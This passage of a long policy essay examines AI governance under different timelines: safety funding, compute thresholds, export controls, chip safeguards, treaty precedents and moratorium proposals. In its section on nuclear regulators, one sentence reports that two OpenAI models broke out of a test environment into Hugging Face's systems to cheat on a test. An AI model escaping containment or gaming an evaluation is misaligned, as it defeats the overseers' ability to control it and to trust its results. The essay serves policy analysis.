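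Most of the field's current funding doesn't directly depend on these shares. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. New donations could depend on these shares much more. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled a scenario in which new money comes only from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, together worth about $300 billion. In the central case, the money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the foundation and the founders become able to sell shares, and then stays level until 2035.

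In this scenario, the field can't use all that money until 2033. It can spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and it leaves about $20 billion unspent over the five years to 2032. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and some of its figures already look low. Manifund expects donors to give twice as much in 2026 as the field in the scenario could use well in 2028, although Chuzeville defines AI safety more strictly and the donations may not all be spent well.

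If the scenario is roughly right and AI arrives in 2030, most of the money will come too late to use. If AI arrives in 2045, there will be time to spend the money, but the share prices it depends on may have fallen by then. An organisation that hires on the assumption of $6.84 billion a year could have to lay people off in a slump, even though a late arrival makes their experience more valuable. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a wave of new money, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. It plans to help organisations grow now so that they can use the money well. This is urgent if AI is likely to arrive early, but even if AI is likely to arrive late, the plan is sensible as long as the organisations could survive without the new money.

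Where the money comes from may also affect what it can pay for. A foundation whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money if its grants led to laws that slowed AI companies. Some funders are trying to avoid this conflict. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving and its main partner now normally give a malaria charity any shares they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. If the largest new donors are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, funders that avoid this conflict will control a much smaller share of the field's money, and work that threatens AI companies' profits may depend on those funders.

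## How long laws, safety institutes and chip controls stay useful

Some of the policies and institutions that governments are creating in the 2020s could still help twenty years from now, while others will probably be out of date before 2030. AI keeps changing after a law is passed, so governments can't set laws aside for later the way a funder who expects advanced AI in the 2040s can invest money now and spend it then.

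Expert staff, powers to inspect companies, records of past incidents and court rulings can become more useful over time. Someone who has examined ten models will be better at examining the eleventh, even if it works differently. A ruling that a regulator may demand a company's test results would apply to new kinds of AI as well as to language models. But rules about particular techniques, such as a duty to monitor a model's written reasoning, become less useful as the technology changes.

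Capacities also decay if nobody maintains them. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the European Commission unit about to gain powers over the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. If a fifth of the remaining staff left each year, probably at most one of the 36 would still be there in 2045. What the others had learned would survive only in written records and in the people they had trained.

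### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, laws most often define the most advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, if training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, regulators presume that it has "high impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra duties.

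Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute thresholds were the best available way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, because compute is related to both ability and risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that thresholds are the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation down.

But better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If *C₀* is the compute it needs today and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after *t* years it needs:

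**C(t) = C₀ / g^t**

With a threefold efficiency gain each year, an ability that needs 10^25 operations today will need 10^25 / 243, or about 4 × 10^22, in five years. A threshold still set at 10^25 would no longer cover it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to hardware. A model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024 and would take about 41 by 2027.

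Threefold is at the low end of the estimates. MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who debated timelines with Erdil.)

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after five years | Time until an ability that needs 10^26 today falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |
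| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^20 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7 months |

The 60-fold rate can't plausibly last five years, since it would cut the training requirement to 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which a single high-end chip can do in well under a minute. Even at the threefold rate, a little over eight years from now one chip would be enough for training that needs 10,000 today. Barnett thinks governments probably couldn't control AI through compute if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

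If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, today's compute thresholds will be obsolete by then, but later ones might still work. It may take that long because it needs far more compute than anyone has yet used, in which case governments could still control it by watching the largest data centres. Or it may depend on a method that nobody has found yet, which might run on so much less compute that a threshold would miss it.

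Training compute is also a weaker measure of a model's capability than it used to be. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power before answering. Computing power used to run a finished model is called inference compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, still beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that imposed duties based on inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or adapt an existing model, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute.

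Fixed thresholds also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. If all 165 were sold in Europe, the Commission's 36 staff would have between four and five models each.

### Changing the number or regulating the company

As training becomes more efficient, regulators have to lower a training-compute threshold to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability. If they instead want to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as companies train larger ones. A clause that lets officials update the threshold is therefore not much help until they have decided which of these goals it should serve.

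European lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. They wrote in *Recital 111* that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with tests of what models can do, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary". In October 2025 the EU's Joint Research Centre published six reports on regulating general-purpose models, some of them on the threshold, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). By February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

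In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in September. EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. Over that period, threefold yearly gains would have made training about 18 times more efficient.

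*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends making regular updates compulsory. California's 2025 law on advanced AI comes close to this. Officials will review its definitions every year from January 2027, but they can only recommend changes to the legislature. Even without an update, the Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it needs staff who can recognise such a model.

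Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating AI companies instead of individual models. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They expect lawmakers would need to update this threshold much less often than one based on models, because companies and their budgets change more slowly. American regulators already oversee many banks and insurers at the company level.

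This approach also lets regulators avoid hard questions about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include the computing used to generate training data, or whether to cover a cheap new model whose design came from an expensive regulated one. They could also deal with risks that don't come from any one model, such as a saboteur on the staff or careless handling of a secret algorithm.

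A spending trigger should remain useful into the 2040s better than a compute trigger would. Inflation of 3% a year would reduce $1 billion to about $570 million in today's money by 2045, while a compute threshold would lose a larger share of its value in a single year at the threefold rate. Ord thinks different companies could be leading as early as 2035, but a spending rule would cover new companies as soon as they spent enough.

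The law's main gap is the cheap AI that Toner worries about. It would cover the company that first reaches a dangerous ability, but not a small developer that matched it five years later for a few million dollars. A government can reasonably rely on a spending trigger if it is worried mainly about takeover by the most advanced AI, but not if it is worried about home-made pathogens. In that case, it would do better to put some effort into DNA screening and other defences.

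### What has happened to recent commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't good enough for its models. Anthropic dropped that promise 29 months later, in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A funder preparing for the 2040s should rely little on any voluntary pledge that becomes harder to keep when a rival catches up.

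Government institutes have outlasted their original purposes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a greater focus on crime and national security. The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Neither government closed its institute, so people who had counted on the institutes' staff did better than those who had counted on their mandates. The British institute went on to run the alignment fund that chose 60 projects.

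The EU has postponed some of its AI rules and strengthened its enforcement powers at the same time. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing to December 2027, and those on AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that industry and member states had doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready.

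The same law gave the Commission's AI Office powers much like those of a competition regulator. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists investigations, inspections, orders to hand over information, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an offence continues. Separate powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

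| Commitment | Planned start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 |
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Still working, with a new name and a narrower mandate |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Began on time |
| EU duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
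| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of advanced models | January 2027 | Due to begin on time |
| Audits of AI developers in Illinois | 2028 | Not yet begun |

The delay will still matter after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities face a separate rule. Companies therefore have 16 more months to release recruitment or credit software that may never be subject to the duties. A system that nobody redesigns could stay exempt for years, though AI products that change often will lose the exemption quickly.

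*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) instead criticizes the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and the EU for postponing the rules without fixing this. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so the EU may face the same choice again in 2027.

Two or three years is a short record for judging institutions meant for the 2040s. So far, the duties that were delayed were those that depended on other people finishing something first. Illinois's audits could be delayed for the same reason, since they will require qualified auditors and agreement on what to check.

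### How export controls look in 2028 and in 2035

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls may help by limiting how much computing power Chinese developers have then. Ord worries that they will have backfired by 2035, because they give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. He writes in Forethought's newsletter that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines.

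Public evidence on Chinese chip production is patchy. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machine used to make the most advanced chips, which until then only the Dutch company ASML could build. The prototype hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Both reports are from 2025, and output may have grown a great deal since.

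If the 2030 date is right, Chinese chipmaking machines will come too late to affect AI that arrives in 2028 but could matter a lot by 2035. The date may be too optimistic, since ASML needed almost twenty years to go from its first prototype to chips on sale, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. But copying a working machine is easier than inventing one.

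Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls lengthen the American lead by two years if AI arrives early and shorten it by one year if AI arrives late. On average, they lengthen the lead only if the chance of early arrival is above one third. In July 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of arrival within four years, while Ord's forecast gives about 14%. Under these assumptions, Kokotajlo should expect the controls to lengthen the lead and Ord should expect them to shorten it.

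If advanced AI is decades away, the real loss may be smaller, because China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. The loss depends on how much the controls sped up that industry's progress, and nobody can observe what China would have done without them. Washington also keeps changing the policy. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after three years in which Chinese firms had reason to look for other suppliers. Controls that are repeatedly imposed and relaxed may give China an incentive to build its own chips without denying it many foreign ones.

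Export controls on chipmaking machines should stay useful longer than controls on chips. When American chips are unavailable, Chinese chip designers gain customers, but Chinese factories struggle to supply those customers without advanced machines. Barnett also supports equipment controls because they help keep chips trackable, whichever country leads. As long as a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, governments can track new chips from the moment of production. If China builds a separate supply chain, tracking will need China's cooperation.

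### Safeguards built into chips

Engineers could build chips that prove where they are, or that show whether their owner is training a model or only running one. Barnett wants governments to require always-on location checks in the next generation of AI chips, which would stop working without them. Monitoring how owners use their chips is at an earlier stage. Researchers have prototypes and demonstrations, but the mechanisms will have to withstand attacks by governments.

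Few policies gain as much from transformative AI arriving late as building safeguards into chips, because each stage has to wait for the one before. Suppose engineers need three years to make a safeguard robust, governments and chip-makers need two more to put it into new designs, and the new chips take another four to replace most of the old ones. A programme that starts in 2027 would then finish in 2036. It would have about a 63% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives on Ord's forecast, and about 30% on Kokotajlo's from July.

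The chips sold in the meantime remain a problem. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink, but Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips can matter more than the share. Better algorithms also make each old chip more useful. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 10,000 untracked chips could in five years train a model that would take 2.4 million of them today, provided they all still worked.

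This is a reason to start tracking chips before the safeguards are ready, even for someone who expects AI in 2045. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this concentrates control in a few companies, and if AI stays manageable for twenty years, the world would live with that drawback for a long time.

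Chip safeguards are also much less useful once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett says a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Hardware safeguards therefore have to be in wide use before such a model exists, and extra years help only if companies don't build one in that time.

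### How long nuclear regulators took to learn

The United States allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations in 1954 and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Critics complained for years that these aims conflicted. Congress eventually split the agency, and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, just over 20 years after the original law.

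The NRC still had much to learn in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A presidential commission found that the NRC had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. The NRC then tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency plans. It had recently begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants, and after the accident it did so at all of them. Barnett lists resident inspectors on this model as an option for AI companies.

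An AI regulator founded in 2026 that took 25 years to reach the same stage would get there in 2051, later than nearly every forecast in the first section. AI regulators should be quicker because they can copy methods that the NRC had to invent. But they will also have to learn from accidents, and the worst AI accidents may leave no chance to apply what they learn. Smaller accidents are already happening. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, regulators will have more such accidents to learn from.

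The NRC also shows that an institution can stay useful after its technical rules become outdated. It wrote its main rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and they fitted other designs so badly that in 2019 Congress told the agency to produce rules suitable for any kind of reactor by the end of 2027. Its inspectors and accident records stayed useful throughout.

### Writing rules now or waiting

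Someone who expects AI in the 2040s can make a good case for waiting. In 2023, lawmakers chose a measure of risk that o1 made less reliable within a year. By 2035, they will know much more about which harms are real and which safeguards work, and will be less likely to burden hospitals and small companies with rules against dangers that never appeared. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that a change in how companies improve their models could undermine the first generation of rules while governments were still putting them in place.

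Barnett replies that waiting makes some later choices impossible. He expects AI companies to grow richer and lobby harder, investors to build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and businesses and armies to come to depend on AI. He considers company influence reversible, social dependence difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. His employer, MIRI, wants an international halt, so he has more reason than most to value the power to impose one. But a government that wanted only modest regulation would need much of the same information about chips and companies.

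However, Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse might turn the public against AI, which would make strict laws easier to pass in 2035 than now. Even then, a new agency would need years to hire experts and learn the work, as the NRC did.

The argument for waiting is strongest for detailed technical requirements, which go out of date quickly and which legislators can write later. It is weak for inspection powers, incident reporting and expert staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main purposes of early regulation is to find out how large the risks are, so delaying it would also delay the evidence that people are waiting for.

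One compromise is to create the agency now and let it set the technical numbers later. The EU did this only in part, writing the 10^25 threshold into the law but letting the Commission amend it, which the Commission had not done by September 2026. Lawmakers could instead make each threshold expire after two years unless officials renewed or replaced it. That would force regular decisions, but it could leave the most advanced models unregulated if an understaffed office or a hostile government let the deadline pass.

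## Whether two more decades would make an international agreement likelier

A government can regulate its own AI companies, but it needs an agreement with other governments to stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model. Past agreements on dangerous technologies took between 7 and 29 years to come into force. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, governments would have to agree much faster than in any of those cases. If it arrives in 2045, they would have as much time as most of those agreements took, though the extra years could also make agreement harder.

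### How long earlier agreements took

Each duration in the table starts from the first serious proposal for that agreement. The last column shows when an AI agreement would come into force if governments proposed one in 2027 and took just as long.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | In force | Years | Same interval from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | 7 | 2034 |
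| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1981 | 1989 | 8 | 2035 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 | 9 | 2036 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1946 | 1957 | 11 | 2038 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1946 | 1970 | 24 | 2051 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1997 | 29 | 2056 |

The starting date for AI is debatable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical treaties, and counting from it would make each date three or four years earlier. But researchers wrote it, and the dates in the table mark steps by governments.

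An agreement that takes eight years has about a 68% chance of coming into force before transformative AI arrives on Ord's forecast, and 34% on Kokotajlo's July forecast. For one that takes 24 years, the chances are about 45% and less than 10%. The real chances are lower, because the table includes only agreements that succeeded. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force thirty years later.

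### Inspections, scares and substitutes

Inspections explain much of the difference between the fastest and slowest agreements. Diplomats in Geneva took up biological and chemical weapons together in 1968. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and negotiators finished that treaty within four years, partly because they left out inspections. The chemical treaty took far longer, largely because the Soviet Union refused until 1987 to let foreign inspectors into its facilities at short notice. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War also made agreement easier. The biological treaty was weak, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

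The ozone agreement required both alarming evidence of damage and the prospect of substitutes for the gases responsible. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on them. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A small number of chemical companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements.

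Waiting for an agreement can give more countries time to build the technology, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested the smaller aim of spreading peaceful nuclear technology under inspection, which made the IAEA possible. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognised all five as nuclear powers. A superintelligence treaty would probably be too late if it came into force only after five countries had built superintelligence.

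Like ozone-depleting chemicals, advanced AI has few producers. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, and only ASML sells the machines that make the best chips. But refrigerators work just as well with gases that don't damage the ozone layer, while superintelligence has no harmless substitute. A government that gave it up could still use narrower AI for medicine or engineering, but would get only some of the benefits.

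Chemical weapons are the closest match to AI for inspectors, because a factory that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for weapons, much as one data centre can run a finished model or train a new one. They are a poor match politically, because most armed forces saw little use for gas by the 1990s, while the US and Chinese governments treat AI as a source of national power. Nuclear weapons involve that kind of rivalry, and they depend on enriched uranium much as AI depends on chips, but a finished model's weights can be copied, unlike uranium.

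### Banning what the other side can see

The nuclear test ban took nine years, even though it began with a scare. In 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for testing to stop. Negotiators reached an agreement in 1963 only by leaving out underground tests. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains, countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from a distance but not one underground.

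According to the same article, governments would probably be unable to verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite for the arms agreements of the 1970s, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. In his example, each superpower wanted to see the other reduce its nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, where the other side's surveillance could see them. The idea needed no new technology, but it took years of thought and governments willing to destroy aircraft they had paid for. Ord suggests that the United States and China could destroy equal amounts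 of computing power in a similar way, or use inspections and chips that report their location.

His comparison works best for shallow cuts. Suppose two countries each declare 100 units of computing power, but one hides another 10, which gives it a 10% advantage. If both publicly destroy 90 declared units, the country that cheated has 20 left, twice as many as its rival. Deeper cuts therefore require each side to know more about what the other is hiding, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already taken into China.

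Inspectors inside AI companies could see things that satellites can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants independent evaluators to work permanently inside every leading AI company, with access much like an employee's. Under a treaty, some of them would have to be foreigners or work for an international body. The Soviet Union took about two decades to accept comparable access to chemical factories, so extra time could plausibly make this part of an AI agreement easier. The location-tracking chips that Barnett proposes would also become more common with each year of sales.

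### What extra years could do for an agreement

Ord believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, though he thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder. People now have to extrapolate to see why AI could be catastrophic. If progress is gradual, they will later be able to see the danger in the systems around them, and leaders who fear for their own families and countries won't need a subtle argument to convince them. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of the race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with a similar implication. In one outcome, the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to overtake it. The country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it stop.

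However, governments may not see the danger from AI in time to act. The ozone hole grew slowly enough for them to respond over several years. A sudden jump in AI's abilities could come without the small accidents that might have frightened them into acting. This is one reason Ord worries about self-improvement, even though he doubts it will cause an intelligence explosion. A later arrival would make an agreement likelier mainly if the takeoff were also slow.

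Ord also expects that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, but unemployed voters might be content with benefits or laws protecting particular jobs, neither of which requires a treaty.

Greater equality between the two countries could help as well. The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. When the gap is large, the leader is reluctant to give up its advantage and the other country fears that a freeze would make its weakness permanent. Forethought's guess that China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in 2045 is therefore partly good news for diplomacy, although a close race also gives each side more reason to cheat.

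### How waiting could make agreement harder

The strongest reason to hurry is that more countries and companies will be able to build advanced AI as training becomes more efficient and chips spread, so an agreement will need more members. Suppose each country that could build a dangerous system has a 90% chance of joining an agreement and keeping to it, independently of the others.

| Countries that must comply | Chance that all of them do |
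|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

Ten countries would each need to be about 98% reliable to be as safe as two that are each 90% reliable. Fear of a catastrophe might make them that reliable, and their chances of complying aren't really independent, because large members could pressure small ones. But with ten possible builders, an agreement has to work much better to give the same protection. Protection would be harder still if companies could train such systems without their governments knowing.

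Relations between the United States and China could also be much worse in 2040 than in 2026, especially after a war over Taiwan, or they could be better. Nobody in 1970 could have predicted when the Cold War would end, and its end helped negotiators finish the chemical weapons treaty. Because nobody can predict relations so far ahead, negotiators have a reason to draft agreements and develop inspection methods while relations are bad, so that leaders could use them if relations improve.

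### Three proposals for buying time

A policy that slows AI changes the forecast itself. Somebody who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 might still end up in a world where AI arrives in 2040, if governments act in time. Suppose an agreement delays arrival by *d* years. A project that takes *T* years then finishes in time with probability:

**1 − F(T − d)**

A two-year delay would raise the chance that a five-year project finishes in time from 46% to 62% on Kokotajlo's July forecast, and from about 80% to 90% on Ord's. It would add little to the chance of finishing a theory of agency that needs fifteen years. Ord's forecast may already include some chance of a ban, since it allows for deliberate delays.

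In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as believing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment. They would study what happens inside models, test them for longer and run their own operations more carefully. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, which suggests that researchers could use the time without waiting for better ones.

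Amodei proposes slowing AI progress rather than halting training. He wants evaluators placed inside companies first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law restricts such deals. Democratic governments would next seek an agreement with China, which The New Indian Express says has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The article also notes a tension in the plan, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while it tries to widen its lead through tighter controls on chips and technology theft. Chinese leaders may see little reason to join a slowdown on those terms.

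Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it, unlike a pause, after which development would resume automatically. He hasn't settled where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling on AI's abilities, a limit on their yearly growth, or a limit on how much computing power companies may use for automated AI research. The moratorium would give people time to establish both that superintelligence is safe and that its builders have a right to build it. Even a 1% risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and Ord thinks it would be very hard to justify imposing that risk if less than half of humanity wanted superintelligence.

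MIRI goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), a draft treaty whose members would promise not to develop, deploy or seek superintelligence by any means. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent it in countries that hadn't joined. Only members could own chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. MIRI deliberately made these duties stronger than those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty can survive some failures to contain a weapon that already exists, but MIRI believes that one country building superintelligence, even by accident, would be a failure for everyone.

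The proposals suit different forecasts. Companies could begin Amodei's slowdown within weeks, so it could matter even if AI would otherwise arrive in 2028. MIRI's treaty would give foundational research as many years as it needed, but judging by how long past agreements took, it would probably come into force only in the mid-2030s or later. Someone who expects AI early might still work on the treaty, since fear can shorten negotiations. The Washington-Moscow hotline and the nuclear test ban both followed within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

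### Computing power behind a ban

Twenty years gained by a ban would differ from twenty years in which AI was too hard to build. If AI is hard to build, companies use each new generation of chips as it arrives and still fall short, so when someone succeeds, there is no large unused supply of computing power to speed up further progress. Under a ban, chips and training methods may keep improving while the most advanced models don't. A company that restarted after the ban could use all of that improvement at once.

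How large the jump would be depends on what the agreement stops. Suppose the number of available chips, measured by computing power, grows by a factor of *c* each year and training methods become *e* times more efficient. After *n* years of a ban, the effective computing power available for training has grown by:

**(c × e)^n**

The table assumes that computing power would otherwise double every year and that efficiency would improve threefold, the low estimate from the discussion of compute thresholds.

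| What the agreement stops | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 7,776 times | 60 million times |
| Large training runs and research on better methods | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Both of those, and all but 10% annual growth in computing power | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

The top row is too pessimistic, because researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them in large training runs. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. An agreement that limits only training would gain time, but takeoff would be much faster if the agreement failed. One that also limits research and chips would come closer to the slow arrival that Forethought expects in the 2040s.

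A ban would also affect safety research differently than technical difficulty would. If AI is hard to build, researchers get slightly better models to study each year, but under a strict ban they would study roughly the same models throughout. Those models would be enough for much of the work Amodei describes, but theories about more capable systems would remain untested. But a ban that lasted would produce inspectors and some experience of cooperation, which technical difficulty would not.

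### Objections to a moratorium

Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire by provoking a public backlash, letting computing power accumulate, or leaving many companies and countries just below the limit and ready to race once it was lifted. But he argues that a long moratorium could also come to seem normal. Investors would then stop funding speculative projects, and the ban would become easier to keep each year. If chips still accumulated, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

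The point about investors is only partly convincing. They would have less reason to fund larger training runs, but companies would still buy chips to run permitted models for more customers, and could later use many of those chips for training. Ord's reply about equipment addresses this problem better, but his approach would also heavily burden ordinary AI users, making it harder to agree on. A limit on yearly progress might leave a smaller reserve of computing power than a fixed ceiling, since developers could use some of the new computing power as it became available.

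Many people think the United States should instead build superintelligence first and use it to disarm its rivals. Ord objects that China would anticipate this. If the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons or overthrow its government, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the technology was ready. This is a good argument against announcing such a plan, though its strength depends on whether Chinese leaders would recognise the danger in time and believe an attack could work.

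Ord thinks that people who expect companies always to follow their incentives underrate moral change. In the early 20th century many intellectuals expected societies to breed or engineer superior people as soon as they could, yet hardly anyone now tries to clone humans, mostly because researchers don't want to. He would like AI researchers to feel the same about making models whose reasoning people can't read. But cloning a person brings little profit or military advantage. Norms against biological weapons didn't stop the secret Soviet programme, so a norm about AI would probably need inspections to support it.

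A more practical objection is that the United States could slow down for a while without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models, published methods and stolen secrets. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead more, though according to the article some of it would probably remain.

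On those figures, the United States could delay by itself for about a year, the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two", but a ten-year delay would need China's cooperation. The delay it could manage alone is also likely to shrink with time, because a country can slow its rivals by slowing itself only while they are following it. If China has caught up by 2045, even a short slowdown may require an agreement.

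### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

Governments at first reacted badly to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side described the slowdown as a Cold War tactic to hold China back. But within two weeks of Amodei's essay, the two governments had agreed to talk.

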